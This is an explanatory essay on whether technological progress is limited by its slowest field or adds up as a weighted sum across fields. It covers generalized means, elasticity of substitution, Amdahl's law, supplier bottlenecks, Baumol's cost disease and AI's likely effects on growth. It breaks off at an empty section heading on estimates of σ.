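# Bottlenecks in technological progress: the slowest field or a weighted sum across fields?

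## What is the difference between a slowest-field limit and a weighted sum?

Technological progress is growth in what people can make, cure, compute or prove with given resources. It comes from many lines of research that move at very different speeds. Over the past half-century the price of a unit of computation has fallen by many orders of magnitude, while bringing a new drug from the laboratory to patients still takes around a decade. Artificial intelligence (AI) tends to widen such gaps, because it helps most with work that can run entirely on a computer. The overall gain from rapid progress in some fields depends on how the fields combine. Mathematicians, economists and computer engineers have each worked on this problem, largely with the same arithmetic.

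A *field* is an area of research with its own outcome to improve, such as chip design, cancer drugs or number theory. The outcome can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as the productivity of a whole economy (Benjamin Jones, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*). A *task* is one step of the work in a field or industry, such as forming a hypothesis, writing code or running a trial. The *rate of progress* is how much the outcome improves per year. It is a growth rate when expressed as a percentage of the level already reached. A *bottleneck*, or "weak link", is a slow task or field that limits overall progress however fast the others become. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example from economics, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to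 test.

### Two rules and the averages between them

Under the slowest-field rule, overall progress is limited to the progress made in the slowest field. An electric airliner needs a motor, an airframe and a battery, and a better motor won't make it fly if the battery is too heavy. Under the weighted-sum rule, progress in each field adds to the total in proportion to that field's weight, regardless of progress in the others. A higher-yielding wheat adds to the food supply even if rice yields don't change.

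Both rules are cases of one formula, the *generalized mean*. Fields come in different units, so the first step is to divide each field's level by its own starting level. Every field then starts at 1, and a field that improves tenfold stands at 10. (Price statisticians do the same with the prices of different goods, as Mehrhoff (2011) sets out.) For fields at levels x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the generalized mean is

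M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

When the exponent p is 1, the formula gives the weighted average, which is the weighted sum. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined when p is 0 because it would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, in which the levels are multiplied together. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, which is the slowest-field limit. The result changes smoothly with p, so p can specify exactly where a case falls between the slowest field and the weighted sum.

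Take two equally weighted fields. One improves tenfold and the other does not move.

| Average | p | σ | One field improves 10 times | One field improves without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (weighted sum) | 1 | infinite | 5.5 | no limit |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Minimum (slowest field) | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic average is the least familiar. The reciprocals of the two levels are 1 and 0.1, their average is 0.55, and the reciprocal of that is about 1.8. If the fast field improves without limit, its reciprocal approaches zero and the average of the reciprocals approaches 0.5, so the harmonic average can never exceed 2. Benjamin Jones uses these two inputs to show how much the result depends on the type of average.

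Any exponent p below zero produces a ceiling of this kind, at w^(1/p), where w is the combined weight of the fields that stand still. If those fields carry only 5% of the weight, the harmonic mean can still rise twentyfold before it stops. In the limiting case of the minimum, weight has no effect, so even a tiny field can hold back overall progress.

Economists usually describe the same range with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, buyers raise the ratio in which they use it by about σ per cent. The exponent p determines σ through the formula σ = 1/(1 − p). At σ = 1, relative use rises in proportion to the fall in price, so the input's share of total spending doesn't change. When σ is below 1, relative use rises by less. At σ = 0.5, for example,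 a tenfold fall in relative price raises relative use only 3.2 times, so spending on the cheaper input, relative to the other, falls to about a third of what it was. Inputs with σ below 1 are called *complements* because each is needed for the others to be useful, and the ceilings appear in this range.

Papers write the formula differently, which can make them seem to disagree when they don't. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses (σ − 1)/σ as the exponent, which is p, and leaves out the weights. In that version output can never exceed the quantity of the scarcest task, whereas the harmonic mean in the table has a ceiling of twice the level of the slow field. But without weights, and with σ at 0.5, two inputs of 1 produce only 0.5, so going from there to the ceiling of 1 also doubles output.

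### Adding up levels and adding up growth rates

"Weighted sum" can mean a sum of levels or a sum of growth rates. Adding levels gives the arithmetic mean and the figure of 5.5. Adding growth rates is more common in economic statistics. If one field grows by 8% a year and another by 2%, and they count equally, the whole grows by 5%. This method gives the geometric mean, because a growth rate is the change in a logarithm, and a sum of growth rates with fixed weights is therefore a sum of logarithms with fixed weights. Anyone who forecasts progress this way has assumed σ = 1, perhaps unintentionally.

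For other exponents, the weights change over time. The growth rate of a generalized mean is at every moment a weighted sum of its inputs' growth rates, as *A New Property of General Means of Order p* (de La Grandville, 2011) shows for capital and labour. A field's weight at any moment is its term in the formula, wxᵖ, divided by the sum of all the terms. If p is above zero, the weight of the fastest-growing field rises towards 1. De La Grandville proved that if p is below zero, the weight of an input that outgrows all the others without limit falls towards zero.

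Suppose the 8% field and the 2% field start at the same level. Overall growth then starts at 5% for every exponent short of the limit that gives the minimum. After 38 years, the fast field's level is ten times the slow field's. Growth is still 5% under the geometric mean, but under the arithmetic mean it has risen to 7.5% and is approaching 8%. Under the harmonic mean it has fallen to 2.5%, because the fast field's weight has shrunk from a half to one eleventh.

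So the slow field takes over gradually. Overall growth can track a weighted sum for decades while the gap between the fields is still small, and a strong bottleneck can still appear later. The weights can be observed, because in the competitive markets that Jones and Tonetti model, they equal *spending shares*, the fraction of total cost that goes to each task. If σ is below 1, we would expect the spending share of a fast-improving task or industry to keep shrinking.

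### Amdahl's law

Adding up the time each stage takes is enough to produce a bottleneck, without any special theory of how research works. Suppose a project takes ten months of design followed by ten months of testing, and new software makes the design work ten times faster. The project now takes 11 months instead of 20, so it is 1.8 times as fast. If design took no time at all, the project would still take ten months, so faster design can at most double the project's speed. These speedups, 1.8 and 2, are the harmonic figures from the table. Speed is the reciprocal of time, so when times add up, speeds combine as a harmonic mean. The same applies to costs that add up, with progress per pound in place of speed.

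Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the enthusiasm for machines with many parallel processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to be inherently sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The housekeeping therefore limited total speed to five to seven times that of sequential processing. Effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

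His paper has no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

where f is the fraction of the work that cannot go faster and N is the factor by which the rest speeds up. As N grows, the result approaches 1/f. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies this to AI in the professions: if a quarter of a job cannot be sped up, the job as a whole can go at most four times as fast.

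Twenty-one years after Amdahl's paper, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to refute it. Three physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories had a sequential fraction of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula allows such programs a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times on 1,024 processors, but the measured speed-ups were between 1,016 and 1,021. They were higher because users with a bigger machine ran a bigger job. They chose a finer grid or more time steps and let the run take as long as before, and the sequential part hardly grew. If f is the sequential share of the time on a parallel machine with N processors, the speed-up for a job that grows in this way is f + (1 − f)N, which is a weighted sum.

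Both formulas are correct, but Amdahl's gives the time needed to finish a fixed job, while Gustafson's gives the amount of work that fits into a fixed time. Developing a drug that must pass a trial is a fixed job, and faster chemistry shortens only the part before the trial. A field whose researchers can turn to questions that suit the faster tool is closer to Gustafson's case. However, Gustafson's formula measures work by the amount of computation, and a grid a thousand times finer is probably not worth a thousand times as much to an engineer who wants to know whether a beam will hold.

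The table above does not allow for moving money and people between tasks. Imagine a laboratory with two tasks, one unit of budget on each, and progress equal to the lesser of the two outputs. One task becomes ten times more productive. If the budget split doesn't change, progress stays at 1. If the laboratory shifts most of the money from the fast task to the slow one until their outputs match, both reach 1.8. Progress then equals the harmonic mean of the two productivities instead of the minimum. Moving the budget also raises the ceiling under the harmonic rule from 2 to 4, because once one task needs no money, the whole budget can go to the other and double its output. The formula that Benjamin Jones derives for a fixed research budget also gives 4 in this case. Two authors can therefore assume the same exponent and quote ceilings that differ by a factor of two. Moving money helps only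 where it speeds up the slow task, and it cannot shorten a two-year follow-up of patients.

### Why economists use a single exponent

Economists call the generalized mean the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function. De La Grandville recounts that Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow arrived at it in 1961 while looking for a formula for output from capital and labour. They wanted output to double when both inputs doubled, and they wanted to reproduce an observed relationship in which income per person varied with the wage raised to a power between 0 and 1. The formula that met both conditions was the generalized mean, with σ equal to that power. The form has remained popular because changing a single number, which economists can estimate from data, moves it anywhere from the minimum to the plain sum.

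The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is still an approximation. It assumes that the elasticity, σ, stays the same whether one input is twice as abundant as another or a million times as abundant. Estimates of σ come from modest historical changes in prices and quantities. Nobody has observed a whole economy in which one kind of work became a thousand times cheaper within a few years, and σ could well be different in that case.

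*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that need a fixed sequence of steps for every unit of output, with no substitution at all. Labour that checks AI output cannot replace labour that does the remaining steps by hand. However, firms differ in how effectively they can use AI. When checking becomes cheaper, AI becomes worthwhile for a different set of firms, so the economy's mix of inputs shifts even though no firm has changed its own mix. For a suitable distribution of effectiveness across firms, total output follows a CES function with σ below 1.

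The derivation relies on strong assumptions. All firms must organise their work identically, capital must be equally productive in all of them, and they may differ in only one respect. The derivation also holds for any σ below 1, so it justifies the shape of the function but doesn't determine σ. Demirer and colleagues also warn that aggregate data cannot reveal how work is arranged inside firms, which may be the more useful lesson. National statistics can show a mild bottleneck even when every workflow has a strict one.

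### Tasks within a field, fields within the economy

The same arithmetic applies within a field and across the economy, though σ can differ between the two. Within a field, in Benjamin Jones's model of research, the outputs of the various tasks average into the field's *rate* of progress. Across the economy, the *levels* that the fields have reached average into overall productivity. If σ is below 1 in both places, slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck". He connects the economy-wide bottleneck with Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving industries to absorb a growing share of spending.

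A small example shows how the two limits compound. An economy depends on two fields with equal spending shares, each improving by 2% a year. Research in each field consists of two equally weighted tasks, the harmonic mean applies across both tasks and fields, and budgets stay fixed. AI then takes over one task in the first field and performs it at unlimited speed, while everything else stays the same.

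Growth in the first field doubles to 4% a year, the most it can reach. The field has half the weight, so the economy's growth rises from 2% to 3%. After 35 years the first field is twice as advanced as the second, its weight has fallen to a third, and the economy grows by 2.7% a year. Growth then gradually falls back towards 2%. Infinite speed at a quarter of all research tasks therefore leaves the economy permanently richer than it would have been, but by a factor that approaches 2 and never exceeds it.

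The limit inside the field applies as soon as the fast task has to wait for the slow one, while the limit across fields takes decades to build up because it depends on how far apart the fields' levels have drifted. If AI had taken over one task in each of the two fields, economic growth would have gone to 4% and stayed there, since neither field would have pulled ahead of the other.

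## Does slow progress in one field hold back the others?

The two fields in that example advanced independently, but real fields depend on each other for parts, tools and ideas. A slow field can therefore hold up research in others, and a fast one can speed it up. A *spillover* is the effect of progress in one field on how fast another advances. Historians and engineers have studied how the parts of a single technology depend on each other, and economists have studied this dependence among the industries and patent classes of a whole economy.

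### Bottlenecks attract effort

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, asked why firms look for improvements in one place rather than another. He reasoned that every firm wants lower costs, but that goal is too general for engineers to know what to work on next. When one part of a machine improves and the parts around it can't keep up, the imbalance shows engineers exactly what is keeping them from getting the full benefit.

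One of his cases is high-speed steel. Frederick Taylor and his associates showed the new alloy at the Paris Exposition of 1900, in a lathe that made heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet per minute, when the previous maximum in hard material was about 20. Ordinary lathes could not exploit the new tools, because their frames could not bear the strain and their drives could not run fast enough. Over the next decade manufacturers redesigned the frame, the transmission and the controls, and some of their work went well beyond what the steel required. They replaced the cone pulley with gears that the operator changed with a lever, and the heavier, more rigid machines also suited jobs that machine tools had not done before.

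In *Networks of power*, a history of electrification from 1880 to 1930, the historian Thomas Hughes called a lagging component a *reverse salient*, after the military term for a stretch of front line that has fallen behind the advance on either side. For example, Edison's direct-current system could supply electricity efficiently only within a couple of kilometres of a generator, according to Tom Standage, quoted in the blog post *Reverse Salients*. Other inventors identified the problem and developed alternating current, which was less safe but, as the historian Andre Millard notes, could cover long distances on relatively cheap wires. Hughes describes many inventors and firms attacking such problems independently, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020).

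Both bottlenecks were temporary because people could see them. The further ahead the other parts got, the more a firm could gain by fixing the slow one. This incentive helps keep the slowest field from limiting progress permanently, much as moving the budget did in the imaginary laboratory. But a new bottleneck forms when the old one goes, according to the technology blog Rough Type.

Effort can also fail. Sixteenth-century armourers knew they needed armour that could stop a bullet, but such armour was too heavy to wear. Rosenberg suggested that in farming, the people who noticed the problems lacked the training to solve them, and many went unsolved until there were agricultural colleges and soil chemists. He conceded that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". Such examples are probably also biased towards bottlenecks that somebody eventually removed.

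### Why the hardest part comes to set the pace

The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, with 20% a typical figure. Such a relationship is a power law. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2011, derived it from a simple model of trial and error. A technology has n parts, each with a cost, and the total cost is the plain sum. Changing one part also changes the cost of others, as a heavier engine changes what the brakes must do. Every attempt at improvement then has four steps:

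1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that its design affects, including itself. Call their number d.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the redesign if these parts now cost less in total than before. Otherwise go back to the old design.

Suppose first that there is only one part, with a starting cost of 1, and that each new design is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. When the cost has fallen to 0.1, only one attempt in ten produces something cheaper, and at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. Each success still halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), so it falls to a tenth of the starting cost after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99.

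Dependence between parts makes this much worse, because a redesign that disturbs d parts has to draw low costs for all of them together. Halving the cost halves the chance of the next success when d is 1, but cuts it sixteenfold when d is 4. In the long run the cost c follows

c ∝ t^(−α), with α = 1/(γd)

where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. It equals 1 in the example above and is higher when good designs are rarer. The number of parts, n, has no effect on α. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, which matches the typical historical figure.

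Real designs are less uniform, with some parts that affect many others and some that affect few. A part can become cheaper through a redesign of any part that affects it, and in the long run the redesign that affects the fewest parts determines how fast its cost falls. The formula for the whole technology becomes α = 1/(γd*), where d* is the largest value, across all parts, of this minimum number of affected parts.

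Suppose two parts of a larger product cost £50 each, and γ is 1. The easiest way to improve the first part changes two of the product's parts, and the easiest way to improve the second changes four. Once the number of attempts has risen 10,000-fold, the first part's cost has fallen a hundredfold to 50p and the second's has fallen tenfold to £5. Their combined cost has fallen about eighteenfold to £5.50, and the second part accounts for 91% of it. After another 10,000-fold rise in attempts, they cost about 50p together. This second fall is only about elevenfold because the slower-improving part now makes up almost all of the combined cost.

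When the costs of two parts add, the part that is harder to improve eventually determines how fast the total cost falls. Saving a pound on either part lowers the total by the same amount, but a part that is already nearly free leaves little to save. The slow part still improves, unlike the sequential work in Amdahl's law, so it limits the long-run rate of progress without capping the total improvement.

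Rosenberg's engineers worked on the part that was holding them up, whereas the model picks parts at random. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better than that. In their formula, though, concentrating on the slowest part lowers the cost once without changing how fast it falls afterward. If a technology has 16 parts, putting every attempt into the slowest gives that part 16 times as many attempts as before. With α at 1/4, its cost is then half what it would otherwise have been. To change the rate, engineers have to change how the parts depend on each other, which the model holds fixed. They can redesign the technology so that each part affects fewer others, or replace the whole arrangement, as the switch to alternating current did.

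It also implies that bottlenecks make progress erratic. When several parts are equally slow, the fluctuations in their costs average out and the total cost falls steadily. When one part is much slower than the rest, the total hardly moves for long periods, then drops sharply when a redesign of that part succeeds. A long stall is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

McNerney and colleagues proposed tests of the model but didn't run them. Engineers' charts of which parts affect which would give d*, but γ is difficult to measure and nobody counts attempts at innovation. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. In McNerney and colleagues' model, for example, a discovery in another field can never make a difficult part easier to improve.

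### Uneven suppliers and the productivity slowdown

US productivity growth has been disappointing since the 1970s, despite very rapid progress in computing and electronics. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) suggested that this uneven progress is one cause. They hypothesized that an industry can innovate only if its suppliers improve together. A better car needs better engine software and sensors, but also better batteries, drivetrains and tyres. The battery in the first Toyota Prius, in 1997, could only assist a petrol engine, and mass-produced electric cars had to wait for lithium-ion cells.

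This goes further than the bottleneck in the two-field example, because suppliers with mismatched technology levels slow their customers' innovation. In the paper's model, an industry's rate of innovation depends on an average of its suppliers' technology levels, weighted by how much it spends on each. The generalized mean is one of the forms suggested for this average. If the suppliers' advances are complements, two moderate advances help an industry more than one large advance and one failure.

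They measured progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. (Their manufacturing data deduct energy and materials as well.) The data cover 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, in five-year periods, and a second set adds 42 industries outside manufacturing from 1987. Government input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other. From these the authors calculated two numbers for every industry and period: the average TFP growth of its suppliers, and the variance of that growth, a measure of how unequal it was. They then used a regression, a statistical fit, to find how both relate to the industry's own growth. Apart from a term for each period, the result for manufacturing was

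own TFP growth = 0.810 × suppliers' average growth − 0.744 × variance of suppliers' growth

The standard error on the variance coefficient is 0.121, so its sign is very unlikely to be due to chance. According to the paper, a doubling of the variance goes with growth "about 0.9 percentage points slower". This is a large difference, since average TFP growth in these industries was only 1.8% per five-year period.

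The penalty rises with the square of the gap between the suppliers' rates of improvement. Suppose an industry spends equally on two suppliers, and one doesn't improve at all. If the other improves by 20% over five years, the equation gives a boost of 8.1 percentage points from the average and a penalty of 0.7 points from the variance. If it improves by 100%, the boost is 40.5 points and the penalty is 18.6. A weighted sum is therefore a good approximation in the first case but a poor one in the second.

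The coefficients also give a rough estimate of the exponent p. If fields start at the same level, the growth of their generalized mean is approximately the average of their growth rates plus p/2 times their variance. The ratio of the two coefficients then implies that p is about −1.8 and the elasticity σ about 0.35, well inside the range where bottlenecks exist. This is weak evidence, because the calculation treats an industry's productivity as if it simply followed an average of its suppliers' productivity.

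For variance to explain a slowdown, it must also have increased, and it did. Across manufacturing industries the variance of TFP growth was about 0.002 before the mid-1970s and about 0.006 in recent decades. Computers, storage devices and semiconductors pulled ahead, while pharmaceutical preparation, basic chemicals and turbine generators fell behind. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level. US manufacturing TFP would have grown by 6.5% instead of 3.3% in 1997–2007, about twice as fast and close to its pace in the two previous decades. (These are unlikely to be annual rates, since the regressions use growth over five years.)

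Acemoglu and colleagues call such magnitudes suggestive and "far from definitive", and some are clearly fragile. One exercise shifts some growth from the ten fastest-growing industries to the slower half, leaving the average unchanged. This adds 0.6 percentage points to manufacturing TFP growth in the published paper, but added 1.1 points in the April 2023 draft. When the regression covers all industries and weights them by sales, the variance coefficient shrinks to −0.303 (standard error 0.280), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It recovers to −0.712 once each industry has its own trend.

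A more basic worry is that suppliers and customers may react to the same events, in which case neither causes the other's growth. To address this, the paper predicted the variance among US suppliers from productivity in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and used only the predicted part. The coefficient barely changed, though the European figures were rather weak predictors. The paper also found no sign that an industry grows more slowly now when the variance among its suppliers will be higher later, a pattern one might expect if some hidden long-term trend were responsible. The effect remains when the computer and electronics industries are excluded, though the estimate is less precise.

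In a sceptical reply in the same volume, *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, Fernald and Piga (2023) point out that the manufacturing dataset looks very different from other productivity data. Those other data show US productivity growth slowing after the early 1970s, speeding up in the mid-1990s and slowing again in the mid-2000s. The bottleneck account does not address these changes. This especially weakens the counterfactual, because the decade in which growth supposedly halved, 1997–2007, falls mostly within the period when other data show faster growth.

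Fernald and Piga then corrected errors in the dataset's cost shares, which made the bottleneck effect, if anything, stronger. But when they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers appeared mildly good for growth. They call the harm from unbalanced innovation "an intriguing conjecture" rather than a proven fact.

Broad categories could hide a bottleneck, since an average over all electrical equipment reveals little about batteries. However, Acemoglu and colleagues report that their US results hold when they merge the industries into 30 groups, so broad categories alone probably don't explain the reversal. They also find a negative effect of about the usual size, −0.820, in a separate dataset that covers the United States and eight European countries. The sign of the effect therefore depends on whose productivity figures one uses, and the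 claim that imbalance explains most of the slowdown has even less support.

Acemoglu and colleagues end with a "strong—perhaps even rash—prediction" that economy-wide productivity should take off if the lagging industries eventually speed up. The regression shows why. In the example of the two suppliers that grow by 0% and 100%, ten extra points of growth for the slow one would raise the customer's growth by 7.6 points, compared with 0.1 points for the fast one. That is close to a slowest-field rule, but the typical spread among manufacturing industries was only about 8 points over five years, so a gap of 100 lies far outside most of the evidence. With a slightly wider gap, the equation implies that further progress by the fast supplier reduces the customer's growth, which the paper's own theory rules out.

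They cite the transistor, lithium-ion batteries and satellite positioning as cases in which removing a bottleneck led to many other inventions. These successes were picked in hindsight, so they illustrate the prediction without testing it. The authors leave open whether markets tend to send research towards lagging industries, as Rosenberg's cases suggest, or towards those already in front.

### How fast fields help the others

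Even in the regressions that find a penalty for imbalance, faster progress among suppliers raises an industry's growth on average. Patent data show the same pattern for ideas. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so the share of a field's citations that goes to each other field indicates where it gets its ideas. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) presents a model in which patenting in a field depends on the number of patents in the "upstream" fields it usually cites.

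Acemoglu and colleagues used a citation network of this kind to repeat their analysis on 633 classes of patents between 1975 and 2014. When patenting in a class's upstream fields grew 10% faster on average, patenting in the class itself grew about 13% faster. Growth was again slower when the upstream fields grew unevenly, with a coefficient of −0.959 on unevenness. By these estimates, a field whose two main sources of ideas grow by 20% and 0% gets about 93% of the boost it would get if both grew by 10%. For gaps of that size, the spillover from the fast field far outweighs the drag from the slow one.

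The evidence is stronger for the effect of average upstream growth than for the penalty for unevenness. Without the broad class of patents that includes computing, the growth effect is as strong as ever (1.377), but the penalty falls to −0.102, with a standard error of 0.260. So the evidence that fields help each other holds across technology in general, while the evidence that unevenness slows progress comes largely from computing. Both effects could also reflect shared causes. For example, a surge of demand for mobile phones would raise patenting in batteries, screens and radio chips together, even if none of the three drew on advances in the others.

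Models of *recombinant innovation* give a reason to expect such spillovers. Martin Weitzman (1998) compared ideas to plants that a breeder crosses to get new varieties, which can then be crossed again. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) retell his example of Edison, who developed domestic electric lighting by combining his light bulb with the existing idea of a gas distribution network. They add an example from more distant fields. Astronomers used existing algorithms to sharpen the blurred first images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and doctors later adopted those algorithms for early screening.

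A slow field limits the number of possible combinations of ideas less than it limits cost reductions. Two fields with 100 ideas each offer 10,000 pairs that take one idea from each field. If the first field grows to 1,000 ideas and the second stays at 100, there are 100,000 pairs. The number of pairs grows in proportion to the fast field, with no ceiling, because the two quantities multiply, as they do in the geometric mean. In some models, mutual spillovers compound into explosive growth. But most pairs are worthless, and researchers still have to find and develop the few that work, which may itself become the slow step.

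AI could help researchers find ideas to combine, particularly when the ideas come from fields that no single researcher knows well. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, a firm chooses how distant the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but yield larger advances, and a successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. AI takes over a share of the research tasks and makes distant combinations relatively easier. But AI also helps the firm's rivals, so each monopoly is shorter and risky, distant combinations earn less. Under certain conditions, as AI automates more tasks, firms first choose more radical projects and then, past a threshold, move back towards incremental ones. Knowledge may still grow faster after that point because small innovations arrive more often, but its growth can also slow.

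The model assumes much of this freedom from bottlenecks. It combines research tasks with a geometric average, so the tasks left to people never cap what AI can add. In two 2025 papers that Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, Joshua Gans treats AI as a tool for filling gaps between known results. He finds the reverse sequence, in which weak AI favours incremental work and only highly capable AI makes researchers more adventurous. Both results could be right, because Gans varies the power of the tool, whereas Bazzichi and colleagues vary the share of tasks it performs.

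Evidence on what researchers do with AI is also mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and co-authors (2026) of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. AI works best where data are plentiful, and researchers with similar tools may converge on the same questions. By contrast, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unavailable, relative to those with known structures. The missing structures had been a bottleneck for research on those proteins, and a tool from a faster field removed it.

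## Does the whole economy grow at the pace of its slowest parts?

Spillovers change how fast each field advances, but they don't determine how much a given set of advances is worth to the economy. Researchers studying the whole economy usually divide it into industries, because governments record what each industry sells and whom it employs. More recently, researchers studying AI have divided the economy into tasks instead and examined which ones machines perform.

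### A weighted sum for small changes

Charles Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that for small changes, the economy's TFP growth is a weighted sum of productivity growth in each industry. An industry's weight is its sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP). For example, if electricity companies have sales worth 4% of GDP and become 1% more productive, TFP in the whole economy rises by 0.04%.

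Under the theorem, electricity counts no more than any other industry with the same sales, even though nearly everyone depends on it, because that dependence already affects how much electricity people buy and what they pay for it. In competitive markets an industry's sales just cover its costs, so a 1% gain in productivity frees resources worth 1% of sales. Those resources are worth about as much in any other use, because otherwise firms would have moved them already. The theorem holds only roughly where monopolies or taxes significantly distort prices.

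Hulten's weights add up to more than 1 because industries sell to each other. In an economy that produces £20 of steel and uses it all to make £100 of cars, GDP is £100, so steel has a weight of 0.2 and carmaking a weight of 1. If both industries become 1% more productive, GDP rises by 1.2%.

Some forecasts of AI's effects use this theorem. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti recount. The estimates differ about tenfold because different numbers went into the same formula. That formula is reliable only if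 AI's effects stay small enough for today's weights to remain correct.

### Slow industries gain weight

William Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, explained why the weights change. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and nobody wants it performed with less. Meanwhile, factory workers produce more every year and their wages rise. Orchestras have to raise wages too, or musicians will leave for other jobs, so concerts become increasingly expensive relative to cars, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying concerts and cars in the same proportion, a growing share of workers has to give concerts, and the growth of the whole economy falls towards that of its slow industry.

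Suppose two industries have equal shares of spending, and one improves by 10% a year and the other by 1%. Each keeps the same workers and equipment, and σ is 1/2, so the harmonic mean applies.

| Years | Fast industry's share of spending | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 7% | 1.6% |

Hulten's theorem holds in each of these years. In year 30, for example, a 7% weight on 10% growth plus a 93% weight on 1% growth gives about 1.6% growth. A forecaster who kept the original weights would expect the economy to grow fivefold in 30 years, but it grows 2.5-fold.

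The example overstates the slowdown because it holds each industry's inputs fixed. If workers and equipment can move freely into the slow industry, as they do in Baumol's model, the fast industry still has 22% of spending after 30 years and the economy is growing by 3.0% a year. Growth falls toward 1% in either case, but how fast it falls depends heavily on how easily people can change jobs.

*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus 2008) found that US industries with slow productivity growth between 1948 and 2001 had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and that their growing share of the economy lowered overall productivity growth. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi 2019) estimates that this effect reduced cumulative US TFP growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014. But the slowest industries did not hold the whole economy to their pace,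 since its productivity rose substantially over those 66 years while several industries barely improved.

### Large losses, small gains

Baqaee and Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to larger changes by showing that the next term in the approximation depends on how much an industry's weight changes when its productivity does. The economist Larry Summers had illustrated the problem with fixed weights using electricity. If electricity's weight is 4% and the economy loses 80% of its supply, fixed weights imply that GDP falls by about 3%, which is implausibly small.

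The generalized mean gives more plausible numbers. If other inputs stay fixed, losing 80% of the electricity cuts output by 14% when σ is 0.5 and by 56% when σ is 0.2. A fivefold increase in electricity raises output by only 3.3% when σ is 0.5 and 1.0% when σ is 0.2. So when σ is below 1, a weighted sum with fixed weights understates the damage from a large fall in one input and overstates the benefit of a large rise. Baqaee and Farhi found that accounting for this nearly tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

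Charles Jones concludes from the same asymmetry that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its harms. Most weak links must be fixed before growth speeds up much, while an attacker with a very capable AI needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

Economists often trace the idea of weak links to Michael Kremer (1993), whose paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that record cold made the seals brittle, and the whole shuttle was lost. In Kremer's model, a product's value is its full value multiplied by the quality of every task. If ten tasks are each done 90% right, the product keeps only 35% of its full value. Perfecting one task raises that to 39%, and each further repair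 adds more than the one before, until the tenth raises the value from 90% to 100%.

Multiplication corresponds to σ = 1, so Kremer's ceiling exists only because no task can be done better than perfectly. Charles Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, used a σ below 1 and included the goods that industries buy from one another. A country with unreliable power makes less steel, so it has less equipment for its power stations, which makes the power supply even worse. Because bought-in inputs account for about half of firms' revenue, this feedback roughly doubles the effect of a problem that hits every industry. Jones wanted to explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, but the same feedback also roughly doubles the benefit of fixing a widespread problem.

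### Estimates of σ

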